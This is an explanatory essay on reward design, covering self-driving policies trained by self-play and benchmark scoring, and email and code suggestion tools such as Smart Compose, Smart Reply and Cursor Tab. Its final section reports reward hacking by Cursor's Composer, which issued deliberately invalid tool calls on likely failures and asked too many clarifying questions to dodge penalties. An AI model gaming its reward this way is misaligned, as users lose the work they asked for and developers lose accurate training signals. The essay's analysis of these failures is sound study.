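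With the simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions in the self-play traffic. In the unfamiliar traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't fall steadily during training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap. Its extra terms for comfortable, well-aligned driving didn't prepare the policy for unfamiliar drivers, so on this evidence the choice of traffic matters at least as much as the number of terms in the reward.

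The benchmark leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, where the Tartu cars had so much trouble. We can also infer little from it about CaRL, which didn't train by self-play. The self-play policy was still far better than a rule-based planner in the difficult scenarios, scoring 46.7 against 24.0 in the unfamiliar traffic. It had learned to negotiate with other drivers, but partly from the habits of its own copies.

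Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing the gap by filling the training traffic with different kinds of driver. They also note that the method needs an enormous amount of training and creates the new problem of deciding how to draw the weights. Their less demanding alternative lets the rule-based planner drive until every manoeuvre it considers would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The learned policy then takes over. In the difficult scenarios this combination scored 48.5 against the unfamiliar traffic, slightly more than the learned policy alone.

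### Human likeness as a reward

If cars trained on copies develop their own conventions, an obvious remedy is to reward them for driving like people. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, did this with a reference model, a network trained on recorded traffic that gives the probability of each action a human driver might take next. The reward for an action *a_t* in state *s_t* is

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

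The task reward covers reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The second term, weighted by α, is higher for actions that are more likely under the reference model. Training also subtracts the usual penalty for deviating from a trusted policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, weighted by β.

The two additions look similar, but the likelihood term favours always taking the most common action, while the divergence favours copying the human mixture of actions. Suppose that 60 per cent of drivers at a junction go and 40 per cent wait. The likelihood term gives ln 0.6, or −0.51, to a policy that always goes and an average of −0.67 to one that copies the mixture. The divergence, where lower is better, is 0.51 for the policy that always goes and zero for the one that copies the mixture.

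In the experiments, anchoring the policy to human driving with the divergence penalty helped, but the likelihood reward, which directly rewards human likeness, contributed almost nothing. Policies were scored on realism using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. Training with the task reward alone gave a score of 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, while adding the divergence penalty gave 0.73. The best score, 0.74, came from using the divergence penalty with no reward for reaching the goal, and adding the likelihood reward to that version changed nothing. Chang and colleagues had noticed that a goal reward makes cars accelerate unnaturally to arrive sooner.

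The realism score also has faults. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. The simulated car went straight on, legally and without touching the kerb, but received a low score for its use of the map. When sensor errors make a recording appear to show a collision, a simulated car scores better if it reproduces the apparent collision.

Chang and colleagues mainly wanted realistic traffic in which to test other self-driving software. Human faults are useful for that purpose but less desirable in a car that carries a passenger.

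A little human data may be enough to teach the conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". They combined a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely with a penalty for deviating from the behavior in 30 minutes of human driving data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human trajectories not used in training. This seems the most promising answer to the priority problem in Tartu, because it needs no formula for giving way. The Tartu researchers had tried to write one but had yet to find a version that works in general. However, recorded drivers can't react, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to these cars.

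### Scoring above a human driver

Most of these comparisons depend on benchmark scores, and the benchmarks use different standards for good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, running the light can raise a car's score, because the scoring ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress.

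Some benchmarks are also too easy to separate good policies from mediocre ones. Distelzweig and colleagues report that a rule-based planner that can't change lanes scored 92 out of 100 on Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenarios, but never above 34 on their own difficult scenarios. Their replacement benchmark also favours a particular way of driving. Once a car has reached its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road, half its remaining score depends on lane alignment and another 30 per cent on keeping to the centre, so a car that moves over to give a cyclist room would lose points.

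*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the electric car division of Xiaomi, shows how much can depend on the scoring. Its best camera-based system scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The components tell a different story:

| Component | Human driver | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
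| Keeping a safe time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The system did worse than the human drivers on all three safety measures but scored higher overall because it made more progress. Whether that is better driving depends on how much a little extra progress is worth, and few passengers would accept more collisions in exchange for it. The system also had help that the human drivers didn't. It generates 64 possible trajectories and uses a network trained on the benchmark's own scoring components to pick the one with the highest predicted score, while the people in the recordings were just trying to get somewhere. In some scenes they hesitated although the road looked clear. The report treats this as a weakness, but they may have noticed something that isn't in the recording.

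Comparisons with human drivers can mislead for another reason. On Val14, the recorded human trajectories score 93.5 when the other cars also follow their recordings. When a formula controls those cars, the same trajectories score only 80.3, because a recording can't respond to changes in traffic. Xiaomi's policy, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 94.3 in the second setting. That is 14 points higher than the recording, but a human driver could have braked for the other cars and the recording could not.

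A reward that uses a benchmark score, or is designed to match one, also has the benchmark's mistakes. CaRL's reward closely follows CARLA's driving score, which also ranks a car that crashes halfway along its route above one that stays parked. Benchmarks are good at exposing bad policies, such as one that never learned to steer, but they are much weaker evidence about which of two good policies should carry passengers, especially when one of them was trained on the score.

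### What developers disclose

Reinforcement learning has begun to move from simulators to public roads, though there is little published evidence. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a driving policy learned through self-play transfers to real-world observations after slightly adapting the software that interprets them. Those results come from benchmarks, so they don't establish how safely the policy would drive on a street.

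Xiaomi went further and put its policy on a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic. *DriveZero* gives the general form of the reward it uses in training:

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Bigl(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_k q_{t,k}\Bigr)$$

The term *h_t* is a penalty for a serious event, which also ends the run by setting *d_t* to 1. The car receives *g_t* once, when it reaches its goal. The six scores *q_{t,k}* run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, compliance and comfort. They are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the quality reward for that step zero. A run has *H* = 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving throughout earns 1 point from these scores. A stationary car that breaks none of the six criteria also earns that point, so any incentive to move has to come from the other terms.

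For the vehicles on the road, Xiaomi trained the policy on its own driving logs and let copies of the policy control some of the surrounding simulated traffic, because rule-based and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. This self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan, which Xiaomi attributes to the benchmark's own rule-based traffic. If that is right, nuPlan can't measure an improvement that Xiaomi considers important enough to use on real roads. Xiaomi's account of the deployment describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road and links to a video, but gives no mileage, collision rate or count of human interventions.

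Waymo has a longer history with these methods. Its researchers argued in "Imitation Is Not Enough" for adding reinforcement learning to imitation. *DriveZero* describes the resulting method, BC-SAC, as a way to make driving more robust in safety-critical situations. Waymo's posts on its current training don't give the weights of its rewards and penalties, so an outsider can't calculate how many minutes of delay would be penalized as much as a collision, or even compare the scores for crashing and staying parked. Xiaomi's formula reveals more of the structure, but these comparisons would still require the size of each penalty.

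### What a car's conduct can reveal

Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, and several different faults could cause this. The car may have failed to detect the bus's flashing lights, or a hand-written rule may have let it proceed when it should have waited. The training data may have contained too few school buses. The reward may also have left out the law, or penalised breaking it less than a long wait. A bystander couldn't tell these causes apart, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the developers rewarded speed over the law.

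The Tartu researchers could separate an exploit from a difference in definitions because they had the reward function and recordings of what the cars did. An investigator with similar access could replay the encounter in a simulator and give the car correct information about the bus. If the car then stopped, the fault would probably be in perception. If it still drove past, the investigator could raise the penalty, retrain the policy and see whether the behaviour changed. Without such evidence, an investigator would know that the car passed the bus, which is serious enough, but not that a training objective caused it.

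The same caution applies to cars that let the driver select a more assertive profile. Reward conditioning is one way to build this setting. Distelzweig and colleagues obtained aggressive, normal and cautious policies from one network by changing only the reward weights it received as input. The aggressive policy reached its goal most often but had the most collisions and the least comfortable ride. The cautious policy collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic leads to risky encounters.

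A manufacturer could produce much the same feel without changing a reward, by raising the target speed or shortening the following distance in ordinary planning software. No one can tell from the profile's name which method the manufacturer used. For people outside the car, the method matters less than whether the assertive setting puts them at more risk. A regulator could test that without seeing the reward, by running each profile through the same encounters with cyclists and pedestrians and comparing the gaps the car leaves.

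## Email completion as prediction and as time saved

Waymo hasn't published the weights in its driving reward, but Google has published the training objective behind Smart Compose, the Gmail tool that finishes a sentence while somebody types it. The objective has no weights to choose. As Chen and colleagues describe it, training maximises the log probability of the text that people actually wrote:

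$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{(x,\,y)}\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *y* is the continuation a person wrote, θ stands for the model's parameters, and *x* is everything the model receives, including the words typed so far, the subject line, the email being answered, the date and time, and the writer's locale. The time helps the model choose between "Good morning" and "Good evening", and the locale helps it choose between "behavior" and "behaviour". If the model gave the writer's next word a probability of 0.5, it scores −0.69 for that word. At a probability of 0.01, it scores −4.61. Google had about 8 billion English messages and trained on four-fifths of them.

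Smart Compose learns by imitation, but the log probability acts as a reward because training increases it. The log probability measures only how well the model predicts what people write.

### When to show a guess

Smart Compose shows its best guess only if the guess's confidence score, which is its log probability adjusted for length, passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues set this threshold so that suggestions would appear at a target frequency, rather than basing it on how much of the writer's time a suggestion saves or wastes.

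Testing every candidate model on live users would have been slow and expensive, so the team relied on two offline measures. Log perplexity measures how well a model predicts held-out text, and lower is better. ExactMatch is the share of suggestions that match, word for word, what the person went on to write. These are the results for a small recurrent network and for the largest Transformer that the team compared on both measures:

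| | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| ExactMatch, one word | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| ExactMatch, five words | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| ExactMatch, overall | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Relative time per suggestion | 9.5 | 38.0 |

The Transformer was clearly better at the training objective, but it took four times as long per suggestion, and Smart Compose has to answer 90 per cent of requests within 60 milliseconds. The overall share of exact matches hardly differed, because most suggestions are short. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Transformer did better mostly where the model's confidence was too low for a suggestion to be shown. A model can therefore improve a lot on the training objective without the writer noticing.

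ExactMatch is also strict. If somebody wrote "Thanks for your help", a suggestion of "Thank you for your help" counts as a miss, even though the writer might have accepted it.

Once Smart Compose was live, Google reported that it saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week. At five characters a second, typing that much would take about six years. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, so the average saving was less than one character per user per week, though many of them presumably never saw a suggestion. The figure also leaves out the time people spent reading suggestions, including the ones they ignored.

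### Likely replies and useful replies

Smart Reply, an earlier Google tool, offers three short replies to an incoming email. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the system was doing exactly what its developers had trained it to do, which was to predict likely replies. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common replies, so they were safe guesses whenever the system was unsure.

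The developers corrected this by dividing a reply's probability by some measure of how common the reply is overall. Suppose somebody writes, "Could you send me the slides?" The model gives "I love you" a probability of 2 per cent, which is also its share of all replies. It gives "I'll send them tonight" a probability of only 1 per cent, but that reply makes up just 0.05 per cent of all replies. "I love you" ranks higher by probability alone, but after the division it scores 1 and "I'll send them tonight" scores 20.

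*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the production version of this correction as light. Full division might overcorrect and favour odd replies that hardly anybody sends. Common replies could also be unsuitable, such as "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone", so the team restricted the model to a prepared set of replies, grouped by intent, and had people check the groups.

The prototype's suggestions were also too similar. When asked for the three most likely replies, it might offer "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Each is a reasonable guess, but together they help only someone who is free tomorrow. If 70 per cent of people want to accept an invitation and 30 per cent want to decline, three acceptances can help at most 70 per cent of them, while two acceptances and a refusal could help everybody.

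Smart Reply never shows two replies with the same intent. The model gives refusals low scores, perhaps because people prefer to decline less bluntly. So if the top two replies include a "yes" and none of the top three is a "no", the system replaces the third with a refusal. When Kannan and colleagues switched off these rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies, people clicked on suggestions about 7.5 per cent less often. The most likely replies were less useful than replies chosen partly for variety, at least as measured by clicks.

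### Corrections for bias and privacy

Smart Compose needed corrections too. It suggested "Did you want to meet him" after a writer mentioned meeting an investor, and "her" after a mention of a nurse. Those pronouns may well have been more common in such contexts in the emails it learned from, in which case the objective rewarded them. Google then removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, which also blocks a correct "her" when the previous email was about a particular woman.

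A model that predicts people's emails well could also reveal one person's text to another. Nobody on the project could read the training emails, and the software replaced rare words, names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Chen and colleagues also report extensive tests to make sure the model had memorised only phrases common to many users. These precautions seem right, but they push the model further towards stock phrases.

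To restore some individuality to the suggestions, Google trained a small separate model on each user's sent mail and blended its predictions with those of the general model. After "Will this work for sm", the general model suggested "small group?" for one test account, while the blend suggested "smartcompose?" In offline tests, the blend worked best when the personal model had 40 per cent of the weight. After launch, the acceptance rate rose by about 6 per cent in relative terms.

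### Gmail's writing tools now

Smart Compose is still part of Gmail. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* lists five languages and says that suggestions, including personalised ones, are on by default. Users accept a suggestion by pressing Tab.

Newer tools write much more of the email. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, an update to Smart Reply that draws on the conversation and imitates the user's style. Google also began offering free access to Help me write, which drafts a whole email from a short prompt. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), a version for eligible subscribers can take facts from a user's files and past emails and match the tone of earlier messages. In November, Google (2026) started extending the version without personalisation to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for organisations,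 again on by default. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* describes another tool, Proofread, which suggests changes for conciseness, tone and style. Such a tool needs some standard of good writing, because the likeliest sentence is often not the most concise one.

Google presents several of these tools as ways to save time. Its announcements describe what the tools do, but not what their training rewards.

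### A reward for saving time

Chitnis and colleagues, at Meta, wrote down a reward for saving time explicitly. They assumed that every character takes the same time to write and the same time to read, and that each suggestion costs an additional fixed time for moving the eyes. Accepting a suggestion saves the time it would have taken to write. The writer pays for reading it either way. Measured in units of the time it takes to write one character, the reward for a suggestion of *L* characters is

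$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent waits}\\(1-\alpha)L-\beta & \text{if the writer accepts}\\-\alpha L-\beta & \text{if the writer ignores it}\end{cases}$$

where α is the time to read a character divided by the time to write one, and β is the time for the eye movements divided by the time to write a character. Chitnis and colleagues estimated 40 milliseconds for reading, 60 for the eye movements and 521 for writing, so α = 40/521 and β = 60/521. A ten-letter suggestion then saves 4.75 seconds if the writer accepts it and wastes 0.46 seconds if the writer ignores it.

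We can work out from this when a suggestion is worth showing. If the writer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$p\,[(1-\alpha)L-\beta]+(1-p)\,[-\alpha L-\beta]=pL-\alpha L-\beta$$

This is positive when

$$p>\alpha+\frac{\beta}{L}$$

For ten letters, the right-hand side is 0.077 + 0.012, or about 9 per cent. The agent should therefore show this suggestion even if the estimated chance that the writer will accept it is only one in eleven, because an accepted suggestion saves much more time than an ignored one wastes.

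The writing time strongly affects this result. The 521-millisecond figure came from Meta's data on handwriting that a device reads from muscle signals, which is much slower than typing. The middle column below uses that figure, and the last column assumes a typist who takes 200 milliseconds per character and has the same reading times.

| Length of suggestion | Minimum chance, 521 ms per character | Minimum chance, 200 ms per character |
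|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 12% | 30% |
| 10 letters | 9% | 23% |
| 30 letters | 8% | 21% |

A single threshold for everybody would therefore show too many suggestions to fast typists or too few to slow ones. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) similarly found that suggestions sped up slow typists more than fast ones when people wrote image captions.

The reward also leaves out the time spent pressing Tab. It gives 0.81 points for an accepted one-letter suggestion, even though pressing Tab takes about as long as typing the letter. The omission hardly matters for a ten-letter suggestion, but it makes the reward too high for very short ones.

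### When it pays to wait

The rule above considers one suggestion at a time, so it ignores the value of waiting for another letter.

In Chitnis and colleagues' example, a writer wants either "this" or "they", with equal probability, and has typed "th". If the agent suggests an ending now, it has an even chance of being right. If it guesses wrong or waits, the writer types the third letter, and the agent can then suggest the last letter with certainty.

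Suggesting now saves one extra letter half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. But the writer has to read two letters instead of one, and half the time has to read a second suggestion as well. This extra reading costs 1.5α + 0.5β on average. Waiting is therefore better when

$$3\alpha+\beta>1$$

With the estimated costs, the left-hand side is only 0.35, so the agent should suggest an ending at once. If reading were about five times as expensive, with α at 0.4, waiting would be better:

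| Expected reward after "th" | α = 40/521 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest now, counting only this suggestion | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Suggest now, counting the next one too | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| Wait for one letter, then suggest | 0.81 | 0.48 |

In the last column, an agent that considers only the present suggestion would show it, because 0.08 is better than nothing, while an agent that looks ahead would wait. But when Chitnis and colleagues calculated the best policies for their language model's 500 most likely words, the two kinds of agent disagreed in at most about 2 per cent of situations. This peak came at values of α between 0.3 and 0.4.

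### Tests on simulated writers

The simulations used sentences of up to ten words from text messages and Reddit. Each simulated writer typed a predetermined sentence without errors and accepted any suggestion that matched it. Chitnis and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms and compared them with a simple rule that shows the top suggestion if its probability exceeds 0.3, the threshold that had worked best in validation.

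The best agent learned from recorded runs of the same rule with occasional random actions mixed in. It averaged a return of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for the rule. The margins of error were nearly 0.2, so the difference isn't significant. Even a real difference of 0.1 would save only about a twentieth of a second per sentence. Training the same agent to consider only the immediate reward gave similar results, which suggests that looking ahead added little.

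An agent trained with PPO saved the writer the most characters, which is Google's headline measure, but it had a lower return because it made more wrong suggestions.

When Chitnis and colleagues raised α to 0.4, looking ahead did help PPO, as the theory had predicted. After a million training steps, its return was 3.14 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 2.65 with a discount factor of 0. PPO still did worse than the simple rule, possibly because the rule used the language model's probabilities directly and PPO never received them.

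Allowing two-word completions lowered the return even for an agent that knew the writer's sentence in advance. This happened because the language model proposed only five candidates at a time, and two-word phrases sometimes displaced the correct single word.

### Timing the cost of a suggestion

Chitnis and colleagues then measured the delays caused by suggestions, which they had previously assumed. Nine people who work with computers copied 42 sentences on a keyboard, with and without suggestions. The researchers found 3,968 cases in which a person typed the same key after the same text in both conditions, and attributed the extra time with a suggestion on screen to that suggestion.

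A suggestion took up 21 milliseconds of the user's time on average. This didn't grow noticeably with the suggestion's length, so the researchers concluded that α should be 0. Suggestions that matched the intended text took about 9 milliseconds, and those that didn't took about 50. The researchers found no sign that people accepted fewer suggestions after seeing many. These timings support the remark by Kannan and colleagues that an unused suggestion inconveniences the user very little.

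Putting the new costs into the reward, at 10 milliseconds for a correct suggestion and 50 for an incorrect one, changes the rule to

$$p>\frac{50}{521L+40}$$

A five-letter suggestion now needs a 2 per cent chance of acceptance and a ten-letter one needs 1 per cent. A language model's top guess will usually have a better chance than that. When the researchers reran the simulation, the best threshold was zero, so the agent should always show its top guess.

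This calculation divides delays measured on a keyboard by the time needed to write a character by hand. With 200 milliseconds per character instead, a five-letter suggestion would need a chance of about 5 per cent, which is still very low, so the correction doesn't change the result much.

The measured delays are more doubtful. A person can press Tab only when there is a suggestion to accept, so a comparison of identical keys seems to leave out every accepted suggestion. The 9 milliseconds would then be the delay from typing past a correct suggestion and would not include the time it takes to decide to accept one. The participants were also copying sentences, whereas someone composing an email may lose a thought when a suggestion appears. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that free writing could give different results.

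### Slower, and preferred

Chitnis and colleagues wrote that real users do not prefer email suggestions that are always on, so something besides speed must matter to users. They cite an experiment by Quinn and Zhai (2016), *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, but its abstract suggests the opposite about what users prefer.

Quinn and Zhai studied the word suggestions that mobile keyboards offer. People copied text with suggestions shown always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. The more readily the keyboard made suggestions, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked it, but they were slower on average. These results aren't evidence that writers dislike constant suggestions in their email, but they don't establish that writers want them either, since completions in the middle of a sentence might irritate people in a way that a row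 of words above a keyboard doesn't.

The difference in speed between the two studies may come from where people look. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) notes that phone typists already divide their attention between the keys and the text. A list of words gives them another place to look. In Chitnis and colleagues' study, the suggestion appeared next to the text, where the writer was probably already looking.

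Quinn and Zhai's result is a problem for a reward based only on time, which would have penalised the version that people preferred. Chitnis and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that suggestions reduced mental and physical effort. If a suggestion spares someone four taps on a small screen but takes a third of a second longer, the reward falls, though the person may be glad of the suggestion.

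Some writers also use suggestions to work out what to write. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. Seeing several suggestions gave people ideas but made them less efficient, and people writing in a second language benefited more from the extra suggestions. Someone who doesn't know how to decline an invitation politely in English may gladly spend five seconds reading the options. Chitnis and colleagues' results can't include this benefit because their simulated writer knows the whole sentence from the start.

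The omissions matter more when the software writes the whole email. A 600-character email takes two minutes to type at 200 milliseconds per character, while a draft of it takes 24 seconds to read at 40 milliseconds per character. A reward for saved time therefore strongly favours the draft if the writer sends it unchanged. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people finished faster with whole-email suggestions but ended up editing somebody else's text, while sentence suggestions gave them a greater sense of control and led to more original content.

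The reward also leaves out the recipients' time. If the writer would have sent 200 characters, a 600-character draft gives each recipient 400 more to read, which takes 16 seconds. With 20 recipients, that adds up to more than five minutes, far more than the writer could have saved. The reward doesn't count any effect that suggestions have on what the writer says or believes, either.

A designer could add these things to the reward, but would have to give each a numerical value. Suppose an ignored suggestion annoys the writer as much as typing one extra character. With the measured delays and the original writing time, a five-letter suggestion would then need an 18 per cent chance of acceptance to be worth showing, up from 2 per cent. If it annoys the writer a tenth as much, the figure is about 4 per cent. The designer can't find the right value by timing keystrokes, and would have to ask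 writers or infer it from the suggestions they accept.

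## Accepted suggestions and rated drafts as the reward

Whenever a writer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or types past it, the developer gets a judgement of it without having to ask. Using these judgements as the reward seems to avoid the need to measure reading times or quantify annoyance.

The fullest public account of this approach comes from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. No maker of email software seems to have published anything comparable. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Often the programmer's next edit is impossible to predict, and then it is best to show nothing.

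One way to do this is to filter the suggestions. Jain cites an outside programmer's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions to offer none when it is likely to be wrong.

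### Three rejections for one acceptance

In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. With a reward of *a* for an acceptance and a penalty of *b* for a rejection, the condition becomes

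$$a\,p-b\,(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so 3 and −1 would give the same threshold as 0.75 and −0.25. In both cases, one acceptance makes up for three rejections, so the designer has still put a number on annoyance. The time-saved reward that Chitnis and colleagues used has the same form, but with their original estimates, one accepted ten-letter suggestion makes up for about ten ignored ones.

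The penalty keeps the model from showing too much or too little. Suppose three suggestions have a 90, 40 and 10 per cent chance of acceptance. A reward that only counted acceptances would favour showing all three, while one for the highest acceptance rate would favour showing only the first. Jain's reward favours showing the first two, for an average acceptance rate of 65 per cent. He describes this as targeting an acceptance rate, but the 25 per cent is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, so the overall rate should be higher.

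Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The company doesn't give the starting rate or a margin of error. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. That is useful if rejected suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that programmers finished their work sooner.

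GitHub reports a similar pattern for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. Its November release showed 24.5 per cent fewer suggestions than the version then in use and had a 26.5 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted, they accepted about 4.5 per cent fewer suggestions in total. They also hid suggestions less often, so they may well have been happier with the new version, but the acceptance rate alone wouldn't be enough evidence of that.

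### Why old records go out of date

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *s* for the code on the screen and *a* for the suggestion. Each update makes suggestions with a positive reward more likely and suggestions with a negative reward less likely. The average has to be over suggestions from the current model, but after an update the existing records come from the previous model.

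Suppose an email model suggests the closing "Best regards" 90 per cent of the time and "Cheers" 10 per cent of the time, and that writers accept "Best regards" 30 per cent of the time and "Cheers" 50 per cent of the time. The average acceptance rate is 32 per cent. If an update makes the model suggest "Cheers" 60 per cent of the time, the average rises to 42 per cent. The average calculated from the old records would still be 32 per cent, and those records contain few examples of "Cheers", which the model now suggests most often.

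Cursor handles this by repeatedly giving users the updated model and collecting new records. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

Another method is to reweight the old records. "Cheers" is now six times as likely as before, so each old record of it counts six times, while each record of "Best regards" counts 0.44 times. The weighted average is 42 per cent, the correct figure for the new model. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, used this method on ordinary prose. They had 74 people write restaurant reviews with suggested phrases on screen, and the reward was the number of suggested words the writer accepted.

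Reweighting works poorly if the new model differs a lot from the old one. If a phrase becomes 500 times as likely, one lucky acceptance can dominate the estimate. Arnold, Chang and Kalai therefore capped the weights at 10, which also discouraged large changes to the model. They estimated that the new model would get more acceptances than the old one, but they didn't test it on new writers. The new model's fitted parameters favoured long words and pronouns.

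Their study also gives a reason to train on acceptance instead of prediction. "I love this place" is a likely start to a review, but a writer may prefer "This was truly a wonderful experience", a much less likely opening that she may not have thought of.

### Accepted, then deleted

Acceptance is still an imperfect proxy. Suppose an email assistant suggests "I look forward to hearing from you" and the writer presses Tab to accept it, then rereads the message and deletes the sentence. Jain's simplified reward would count this as a success.

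People do revise suggestions after taking them. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) examined how students used code suggestions and identified 71 "slow accepts", in which a student typed out the suggestion instead of just pressing Tab. In 53 of them, the student immediately modified the suggestion afterward. The study found no deletions after a slow accept. We can infer little from these cases about suggestions taken with Tab, but a system that counts only presses of Tab would also miss most slow accepts.

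A reward for acceptance can also favour words that the writer was about to type anyway. If an assistant offers "you" after "Thank" and writers accept it 95 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.70. A useful 40-character sentence with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of only 0.05, although it inserts 12 characters on average, compared with about three for "you". GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in Copilot. The company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

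More seriously, a writer may accept a fluent sentence that is false. An assistant might add "I've checked these figures with the finance team" to an email when nobody has. If the writer is in a hurry and accepts it, the reward is the same as for a true sentence.

Signals that arrive later can catch some of these failures:

| Case | When the writer presses Tab | When the writer sends the email | After the recipient replies |
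|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence accepted, then deleted | Looks good | Looks bad | No information |
| Word the writer was about to type | Looks good | Looks good | No information |
| False sentence the writer missed | Looks good | Looks good | May look bad |

GitHub now also optimises for characters that users accept and then keep, and reports a 20 per cent increase. Cursor's coding agent makes larger changes on request. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed periods. A language model also reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. Cursor uses these measures to compare versions of the software that runs the agent.

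The natural time to check whether an accepted suggestion is still in an email is when the writer presses Send. But a writer might delete a good sentence because a meeting was rescheduled, or leave in a poor one because it's late. The check also can't identify words the writer would have typed anyway. A developer could estimate what suggestions add by hiding them at random from some users and comparing how long people take to write, though that would measure the average benefit and not the value of any one suggestion.

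False statements in email are harder to catch than bugs in code. A test can expose a bug within seconds, but a false claim about the finance team may go unnoticed for weeks, and the developer may never hear the recipient's complaint.

Explicit rejections can also inform the reward. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a completion as cancelled only if the user presses Escape, clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor, because these actions are more likely to indicate frustration than continuing to type. An email assistant could penalise a cancelled suggestion more heavily than an ignored one.

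### Two ways around Composer's reward

Cursor later used a similar method to train Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, updates the model, tests it for serious faults and releases it. The paper also reports two cases of reward hacking.

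Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

The policy gradient formula explains why this worked. A discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0, since neither changes the model. With Tab's illustrative figures, attempting a task with a 20 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.05, so a broken call is the better choice. Tab's designer wants it to show nothing when success is unlikely, but a user who has asked Composer for help gets nothing from a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

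In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking too many. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Without that change, Composer could have stopped editing code, much as a self-driving car could avoid penalties for bad driving by staying parked.

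Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work will complain. But The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports Cursor's warning that training on artificial tasks had made a later version more prone to reward hacking.

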